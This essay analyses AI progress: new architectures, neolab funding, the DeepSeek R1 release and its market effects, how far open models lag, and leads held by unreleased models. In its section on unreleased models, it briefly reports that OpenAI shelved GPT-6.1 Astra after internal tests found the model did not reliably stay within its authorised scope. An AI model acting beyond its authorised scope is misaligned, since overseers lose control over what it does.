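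Training HRM-Text took about 10²¹ operations, roughly a twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's total. Wang and colleagues trained HRM at only two sizes, 0.6 and 1 billion weights, too few to show whether its advantage grows with size. The model handles only 4,096 tokens at a time, and Sapient Intelligence says it is not yet trained for chat or for following instructions. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), by other researchers, builds similar recurrence into a compact language model, but its stated aim is to explore adaptive reasoning at that size, not to compete with large models.

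### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

The AI company Pathway describes its Dragon Hatchling (BDH) design as brain-inspired. It uses many artificial neurons, few of them active at once, and a form of linear attention whose memory records which neurons have been active together. In a 2025 paper, Pathway tested models of up to about a billion weights and compared them with GPT-2, an LLM from 2019. That comparison can show that the design learns language, but it provides very little evidence about whether it can compete with current LLMs.

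*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that addresses HRM's main weakness. This puzzle solver has 150 million weights and did not train on the evaluation puzzles or their examples. It reads a new puzzle's examples one at a time, updating its memory after each. It then revises a separate working state many times, consulting the memory, before answering. Its weights stay fixed throughout. It solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (29.5%), a lower score than HRM's but under harder conditions.

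Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, in its cheapest setting, scores 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, about 57 times as much. After OpenAI cut that model's price by 80% at the end of July 2026, it cost 11 times as much. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* used the smaller figure in its headline and reported the researchers' view that BDH-CQ signals a "post-transformer" era. But the comparison is between the cost of renting a chip to run a puzzle solver and the retail price of a general model that also writes programs and translates letters.

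The researchers also tested how far BDH-CQ could extend a rule. They gave it examples of sorting two to four coloured bars by height and asked it to sort more. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but solved only 29 of 36 cases with six and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding an example with eight bars raised that last score to 13 of 24. On this task, it had learned a method that worked near its examples rather than a general procedure for sorting. When the task was to extend a line to the edge of a grid, however, longer distances caused no errors.

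Outsiders can't study why, because Pathway keeps the model's dimensions, update rules and full training method secret. Co-authors of the paper carried out the audit of the headline score, which Engdahl and colleagues call independent. But the auditors work at other institutions and tested the system without seeing its weights, so the score is probably right. Language, mathematics and larger models are listed as future work.

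### Test-time training and continual learning

With test-time training, a system adjusts its weights after it receives a problem. Suppose that a puzzle comes with examples (x₁, y₁) to (x₃, y₃). The program makes variants of them, measures the model's total error on these, and moves the weights w a little way downhill:

w ← w − η·∇(total error)

where η sets the size of the step. After many steps, the model answers the actual question.

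ARC Prize (2025) credits this method, along with data variants, for the winning entries in its 2024 and 2025 competitions. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set at $0.20 per puzzle. The best general commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. NVARC combined a test-time-trained model with components based on TRM, which another team had published months earlier.

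An even smaller program, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 weights and looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's examples. It solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. This result makes HRM's 31% from the evaluation puzzles alone look less surprising.

In test-time training, each step takes about three times as much computation as reading the same text, so a hundred steps on a set of examples take about 300 times as much as reading them once. These systems also usually discard the new weights when they move to the next puzzle. Continual learning would require keeping them, but networks that keep training on new material tend to lose older skills because the same weights are used for both.

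Google researchers proposed a way around this in November 2025, called nested learning. In a standard transformer, the contents of attention change with every token, while the weights never change after training. Nested learning adds update speeds between these two extremes. Some parts of the network might update every few dozen tokens, others every few thousand, and others very rarely, so that the slower parts can absorb new information without overwriting everything. The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle and tested it with up to 1.3 billion weights. It did slightly better than transformers of similar size on standard language tests.

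Those results come from Google itself, at a far smaller scale than its products. They also don't test the most important claim, that a system could work for months and improve at its job while keeping its earlier abilities and its safety training. A convincing test would give the system a long series of new tasks, then check its performance on both the first tasks and the last. If the method works, an existing LLM developer is well placed to use it, since the slow parts can be ordinary transformer layers, and the new paradigm would then arrive inside a familiar product.

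### World models

LeCun's preferred alternative is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen in an environment. A program that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts a summary. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, s(x), another turns the hidden part into s(y), and a predictor P learns to reduce the difference

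‖P(s(x)) − s(y)‖²

Giving every video the same summary would trivially make this zero. JEPA systems use various methods to prevent that, such as updating the second network only slowly, as a running average of the first.

The largest well-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. It has 1.2 billion weights and learned from over a million hours of video. Meta then trained a predictor on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, so that the system could predict the result of a movement before choosing it. According to Meta, the robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is useful evidence for robotics, where LLMs have little suitable training data. But the tasks lasted seconds, and the planner needed a picture of the goal. The experiment provides no evidence that the system could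 write a program or plan a week's work.

Meta published the weights of V-JEPA 2, so other laboratories can test it, but comparing it fairly with LLMs is hard because they do different jobs. A world model like this might first become useful as a component that an LLM uses before moving a robot.

### Neural operators for physics

A neural operator learns to turn one function into another, such as today's temperatures across a region into tomorrow's. The best-known type, the Fourier neural operator, splits the input into waves of different lengths. It multiplies the longer waves by learned numbers, discards the shortest, and turns the result back into a map. Because the learned numbers apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can work at several resolutions.

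The 2020 paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator reported that it solved a fluid-flow problem up to a thousand times faster than a conventional solver. Nvidia's FourCastNet later used the method to forecast global weather in seconds, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run it alongside its own models. Neural operators have thus gone furthest into practical use by outsiders among the systems in this section.

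They are also the least likely to become general AI by themselves. A neural operator that predicts the weather can't answer questions about it, and it has to learn from the output of conventional simulations or decades of measurements. Reports of "a new kind of AI that is a thousand times faster" may well be true of these systems and still have no bearing on LLMs.

### What the neolabs have shown

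Much of the money for new approaches goes to neolabs, recently founded research companies with few or no products. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs in two years, with a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them (at most ten) had released anything commercial. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations.

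Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever founded in June 2024, has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. SSI says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans no earlier product, so customers can't test its progress, which is one reason it attracts rumours. The funding shows that investors believe in Sutskever. They may have seen more than the public has, but $1 billion of it arrived within four months of the company's founding, when SSI can have had little to show them.

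Thinking Machines Lab has raised $2 billion and has released more. It sells Tinker, a service for customising models, and offers customers Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer based on the same idea as HRM. Inkling's results suggest that recurrence is useful, but also that it is reaching the market as an improvement to the transformer.

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026 and started Core Automation. Press reports said he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for a system that would learn continually and from much less data. Neither company is known to have released a general model that competes with the leading LLMs, but both are less than a year old.

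Lack of computing power doesn't explain the missing results. At HRM-Text's prices, a training run as large as GPT-4's would cost about $29 million (20,000 × $1,472). The average neolab has raised nearly $800 million, and although a few companies hold much of the total, many of the others could pay for such a run. They couldn't outspend the largest developers, which now train well beyond GPT-4's scale. A typical neolab can therefore afford to prove that a method works, but would need a partner or a very large gain in efficiency to take the lead with it.

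### Signs that a candidate is near

The most informative evidence would be scaling curves for the new system and a well-tuned transformer, both trained on the same data at four scales from 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations. At HRM-Text's prices, the eight runs would cost about $330,000. Even ten times that, to cover tuning and failed attempts, would be a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars. An advantage that held steady or grew over this thousandfold range would be worth taking seriously. A spectacular score from a single small model doesn't show whether the advantage would last at larger scales. When a well-funded laboratory claims a large gain in efficiency but shows no larger model a year later, the most likely explanation is that the gain shrank at larger scales.

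Replication by outsiders would provide more evidence than another announcement from the developer. Because HRM's code was open, ARC Prize could discover within weeks that the architecture mattered less than the training loop. Nobody can run the same kind of check on BDH-CQ. A good replication also swaps parts in and out, because a system's score can be genuine but come from something that any transformer could copy.

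A near candidate would also be general, with one set of weights that handles language, programming and unfamiliar puzzles, including tasks its designers didn't have in mind. In 2025, HRM used a separately trained network for each kind of puzzle. HRM-Text has come closer than most because it covers several subjects with one network, but it still doesn't handle long documents, hold conversations or use tools. Systems that do all this also leave practical traces, such as support in standard software, prices and customers.

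None of the candidates had shown all these signs by late 2026. In May, traders on Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* gave a 28% chance of such an advance by the end of the year, though few people had traded. The question also counts a diffusion model or a transformer fused with other components, if it is significantly better than earlier LLMs. A new learning method from a small laboratory would have to meet a much stricter standard.

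## What the DeepSeek release changed and what it did not

No neolab has yet surprised the public the way DeepSeek did in January 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, and few people outside AI had heard of it before that month. On 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost 17% of its market value, or about $589 billion. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the largest one-day loss in stock-market history.

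The news behind the fall had been public for at least a week. DeepSeek released its language model V3 on 26 December 2024 and within a day published a technical report that put the training cost at $5.6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the market's reaction to 24–27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had spread. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of public attention on the same day.

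The episode was close to a natural experiment in how investors' expectations change. The published cost of V3 had not changed in the month before 27 January, but investors' beliefs about it had. R1 did add some news, because it showed that a cheap base model was good enough to build a strong reasoning model on. But anyone could have downloaded R1 a week before share prices fell.

### What was new in V3 and R1

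V3 is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Let u be the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. For each expert i, the network computes a score σ(u·e(i)), where e(i) is a list learned in training, and then runs only the experts with the highest scores. The output is

u + Σ S(j)(u) + Σ g(i)·E(i)(u)

where the S(j) are shared experts that run for every token, the E(i) are the chosen experts, and the g(i) are their scores, rescaled to add up to one.

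Such a network can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simple remedy, in which the program adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

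V3 also needs less memory for the text it has already processed. Instead of storing a token's full keys and values, it stores one short list of numbers in each layer and recovers them by multiplying that list by learned tables. The list and a small key for the token's position total 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or 70,272 bytes per token at two bytes a number. The 8-billion-weight transformer in the earlier example needed 131,072 bytes per token, although V3 has more than 80 times as many weights.

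To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Its method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each problem many times and compares the attempts with each other. An attempt that earns reward r gets the score

(r − mean)/standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the same group of attempts. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the first group more probable and those in the second less so. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how well an attempt was going, and the comparison within the group saves that expense.

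DeepSeek's release is the best-known surprise from an obscure laboratory, but it involved no new paradigm. Everything in it stayed within the transformer, as DeepSeek notes in its report on V3. DeepSeek had already used the compressed memory and its form of mixture of experts in V2, and OpenAI had shown four months before R1 that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

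DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a restricted version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The company multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
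| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The 2.788 million chip-hours reported for V3 are believable. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, that is about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of its maximum. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.5 million hours from general formulas and concludes that V3's architecture does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws". The token count remains unverified, however. Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can check the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on.

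The total covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report says that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. Salaries and the purchase of the chips are also left out. In January 2025, Amodei relayed an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation as those used for V3, worth about $1 billion. At that price of $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips for V3 alone would have cost about $41 million. DeepSeek also trained V3 on outputs from a model in the R1 series, and the total doesn't include the cost of that model.

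The figure of about $5.6 million for V3 also excludes R1's own training. Taboga puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, citing a *Nature* article published in September 2025, nearly eight months after Nvidia's shares fell. The final runs for V3 and R1 together therefore cost about $5.9 million.

Much of the shock came from comparing the cost of V3's final training run with the billions that US companies were spending in total. A fairer comparison is with the final runs of other models. Stanford's AI Index estimated about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". On these figures, V3 was about 5 to 30 times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than a thousand times cheaper.

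### Did capability or efficiency leave the trend?

DeepSeek's models did not set a record on the ECI. These are the scores in Epoch AI's table of May 2026, which differ by a fraction of a point from those in other editions:

| Model | Release | Open weights | ECI | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 2.7×10²⁵ (speculative) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Yes | 129.1 | 3.8×10²⁵ |
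| o1-preview | September 2024 | No | 136.0 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Yes | 129.4 | 7.8×10²⁴ |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | 142.8 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Yes | 133.1 | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.9 | 3.5×10²⁴ |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | No | 141.6 | Not given |

R1 came out about a month after o1 and scored 3 points lower, which is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so R1 may have been as good as o1, but there is no sign that it was better. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December. It released the smaller o3-mini eleven days after R1, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes that release as a response. OpenAI could hardly have developed the model in eleven days, so R1 probably influenced the release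 date rather than the model itself.

The efficiency of V3 is harder to judge. Amodei argued that it was "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so matching a model from a year earlier should cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the year-old models on the scaling curve, so a normal rate of progress would make it about eight times cheaper than they were.

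Epoch AI's estimates of computation give almost exactly that ratio, since 2.7×10²⁵ is about eight times 3.3×10²⁴. But the ECI doesn't support Amodei's factor of two, because V3 scores higher than the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without that factor, V3 was twice as efficient as the trend predicted, or six months ahead at the yearly rate he assumed. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it was about a year ahead. Amodei could reply that Sonnet remained much better at practical programming, which benchmarks may miss. He also runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chips, so he had reasons to make V3 look ordinary.

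V3's efficiency was therefore somewhere between on trend and about a year ahead, and the estimate for Sonnet is too uncertain to narrow that range. Even a year would be a moderate gain compared with those from earlier AI methods. DeepSeek's prices made the gain look much larger. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, 27 times as much. But prices include a profit margin, and a newcomer may accept a small one to win customers.

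### A real surprise about who could do it

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposing view that R1 was a "punctuation event" because DeepSeek had cut the cost of a training run from over $100 million to a few million. V3 did beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the computation, but Llama had used an unusually large amount for its ability. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had matched Llama in September 2024 with about a fifth of the computation, so a large part of the saving had already appeared in another Chinese model.

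The case for a surprise is stronger when it comes to who could reach the frontier, and how soon. Strong open models of autumn 2024, such as Qwen2.5-72B, scored a little over 129. Four months later, R1 scored 10.5 points more. That gain would have taken more than eight months at 15 points a year, and about sixteen months at the rate before 2024. Open models therefore jumped ahead of trend by roughly four months to a year, although the frontier as a whole did not. Most of the jump came from applying the kind of training behind o1 to an open model.

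R1 also changed what outsiders could reasonably believe about how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. R1 passed the level of o1-preview a little over four months after OpenAI released it, near the low end of that range. Anyone who thought in December 2024 that Chinese developers were more than a year behind had good reason to reconsider. Amodei called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate an expected fall in cost.

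Because DeepSeek published the weights, the ability also spread beyond the company. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that V3 can run on a $10,000 server at nearly 20 tokens a second. R1 is the same size, so a question that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight minutes. That is too slow for a popular chatbot but fast enough for a university group or a small company that wants to study the model.

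On 29 January, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models, that is, trained on their outputs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* noted that no confirmation had appeared by early February. If the claim is true, R1 is weaker evidence that a newcomer could have reached the frontier without a leader's models to train on.

### What moved, and for how long

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares reasoned that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. This follows if developers keep training the same models. But if a tenfold saving leads them to train models with ten times as much computation, demand for chips doesn't fall. Amodei predicted the second outcome and called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

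The pattern of losses fits the investors' theory. From Friday's close to Monday's, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 fell only 1.5%. Meta, a big buyer of chips, rose 1.9%, and Amazon rose 0.2%. Taboga warns that these are raw price changes during an earnings season, so they don't isolate the effect of R1. But Nvidia's 17% fall in a single day is hard to explain without R1.

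The theory didn't hold up well. By the summer of 2025, Nvidia was worth more than it had been before the fall. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Bogaart and colleagues report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and mid-2026, in line with an earlier projection. Spending might have grown faster without R1, but these figures show no slowdown.

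Customers were slow to move as well. Taboga has estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models:

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from the four leading US laboratories (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

A year after R1, the leading laboratories' share had barely changed. The large shift came in the first half of 2026, when open models were better and many more companies were producing them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used" R1 for economically valuable work. This exaggerates, given how quickly people in China adopted it, but the OpenRouter figures point the same way. Those figures cover only one marketplace, and part of the increase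 in tokens comes from the marketplace's own growth.

Long-term interest rates should rise if people expect much faster economic growth, so they offer a broader test of expectations. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) examined US government bonds around 47 model releases, including V3 and R1. In his simplest comparison, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. A regression that accounts for overlapping releases gave slightly larger effects.

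This result is hard to interpret. Among the open releases, the effect of Chinese models was not clearly different from that of others, and a model's test scores made little difference. The windows ran for 15 trading days on each side of a release, so those for V3 and R1 overlap and also include other news. The results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

Björkegren also found that Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases. This is weak evidence against a special effect from R1, since R1 is only one of 23 open releases in his sample. R1 seems to have changed beliefs about China, prices and chip demand much more than beliefs about when general AI will arrive.

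### The argument over export controls

The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and both supporters and critics of the restrictions cited R1 as evidence. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with fewer chips learn to use them more efficiently. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. If it had 50,000, that was within a factor of two or three of what he guessed the major US companies had. He thought the controls would matter later, when the best models needed millions of chips.

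These claims are compatible, because a shortage can encourage efficient engineering and still hold a country back at larger scales. We can't settle whether the controls helped DeepSeek, because nobody can observe what the same engineers would have done with unlimited H100s. However, American companies with plenty of chips were also finding large efficiency gains, which makes it doubtful that scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's.

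Governments reacted more to the risk of sending data to China than to R1's abilities. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government followed with a similar restriction in July. A US bill to stop federal agencies from using AI from "foreign adversaries" had not passed by August 2026.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% that day (Weijin, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). According to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* (2026), Nvidia was worth $5 trillion at the close, about 45% more than before its share price fell in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the release most affected the shares of other Chinese companies.

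In a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald, analyst Lian Jye Su said that investors now expected new competitors and had priced this in. That is plausible, but investors also had less to react to with V4. Artificial Analysis ranked it among the leading open models but not clearly above its rivals. The more notable news was that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run best on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which could eventually weaken the effect of US export controls.

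Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, provides a better comparison because it came close to the frontier, as R1 had. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. But running the whole index on K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was about half as fast. There was no new claim about cheap training. Share prices moved as follows:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
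|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about the cost of making AI and K3 as news about one more supplier at existing prices. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have few other businesses, suffered most. The July figures are harder to interpret than those for R1, because chip shares were already falling for other reasons and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Still, the Nasdaq fell by almost the same amount both times, apparently for different reasons, so the size of a market fall is a poor guide to how far AI has advanced.

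K3's success also showed how computing capacity limits small laboratories. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough capacity to serve them. About a week after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the same index.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. For each day, its researchers took the leading open model and found the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. They used a generous test, counting the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of their simulated re-estimates of the index. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

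The average difference in score was 8 points. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months, which is closer to the stricter figure. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The gap has therefore not closed since R1, even though open models have become far more useful.

The real lag may be longer than the index suggests. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers target the public ones more directly. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. Estimates for particular skills are higher. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Interconnects objects that such tests run every model in a simple standard setup, while developers train their models for more elaborate tools like Claude Code. This could distort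 the comparison in either direction.

If open models depend partly on copying closed ones, they may also lag more on long tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody has independently confirmed this. Taboga explains why copying has limits. If a copy has a chance ε of departing from its teacher at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 1%, this is 18% for a task of 20 steps and 87% for one of 200. The copy was not trained on examples of its teacher recovering from such mistakes, so it may not recover from them. Further reinforcement learning can teach it to, but that takes more computing power.

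### What a reader could have checked in January 2025

A careful outsider could have worked out most of this before 27 January. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research. R1's published results showed it roughly level with o1, which had been out for a month, and OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3. The right response was to expect more competition from China and lower prices, but to leave one's estimate of how capable the world's best AI was almost unchanged.

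The same checks work for other sudden releases. The first is when the main evidence became public, since a sudden price move over a month-old fact is not a sign of a new capability. A cost figure should be compared with another of the same kind, such as the cost of one final training run with that of another. A model that is astonishing for its size, price or country should also be compared with the best model overall.

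DeepSeek is a weak precedent for a shock from a secretive laboratory. It had described its main architectural ideas when it released V2, published V3's costs a month before the panic, and may have owned a billion dollars' worth of chips. Most people had not been paying attention. A laboratory that kept its work secret would leave outsiders far less to check.

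## How far unreleased models have been ahead of public ones

Outsiders could check almost everything about R1 because DeepSeek had published its weights and methods, whereas they can check much less about a model that stays inside a company. But developers have disclosed enough about several unreleased models to estimate how far ahead of public models they were. The table measures each lead from the earliest recorded date that the company had the capability to the date when outsiders could use that model or one about as good.

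| Case | Inside the company by | Disclosed | Open to outsiders | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 February 2023 (in Bing, unnamed); 14 March 2023 | 6 to 7 |
| Method behind reasoning models | Mid-2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 (o1-preview) | About 14 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 27 November 2025 (DeepSeek's open model) | About 4 |
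| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 (selected organisations); 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 1.4 or 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (first customers) | At least 1 |
| Research version of Claude | 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | At least 1 to 2 |
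| Model behind 722 manuscripts | September 2026 | September 2026 | Perhaps November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | About 2, or more |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

### Where the dates come from

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says that training ended in August 2022. The company then spent months testing the model and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. During those months, the best public model was GPT-3.5, which was most of a year's progress behind GPT-4. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February 2023, but confirmed this only on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

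The second row gives the date of a method rather than a finished model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Customers first got a reasoning model from OpenAI in September 2024.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the result within days of the contest and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Google announced a gold-medal score for its own system two days later, so OpenAI had almost no lead over its closest rival. In November, DeepSeek released the weights of a mathematics model that, according to DeepSeek's own tests, did as well on the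 same problems. That result is a little less impressive because the problems had been public for four months.

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The second figure in the table is based on treating Claude Fable 5, released in June, as the public equivalent.

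By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had used what it called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" to solve ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made much progress for at least a decade. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. The true lead is longer than the month in the table, because the model must have existed for some time before OpenAI wrote up the proofs.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the least well documented case. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

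On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model, which was also behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. OpenAI has not said which product, if any, the model became. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared Astra's initial training. If so, customers waited about two months for something similar.

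### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes the note at length. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. He had tried to produce a written version, which ran past 250,000 pages.

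The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them and against malicious code in the original files.

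IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled all 175,187 modules. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the *New York Times* he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Little doubt remains that the proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out why it works.

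The case provides much less evidence about unreleased models. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude Alpöge used. His timeline, which he says Claude compiled, runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. He may have used Fable 5.2 about a month before its release, an older public model, or a model Anthropic still hasn't released. Reports that credit an unreleased Claude with the proof are therefore based on a guess about the version.

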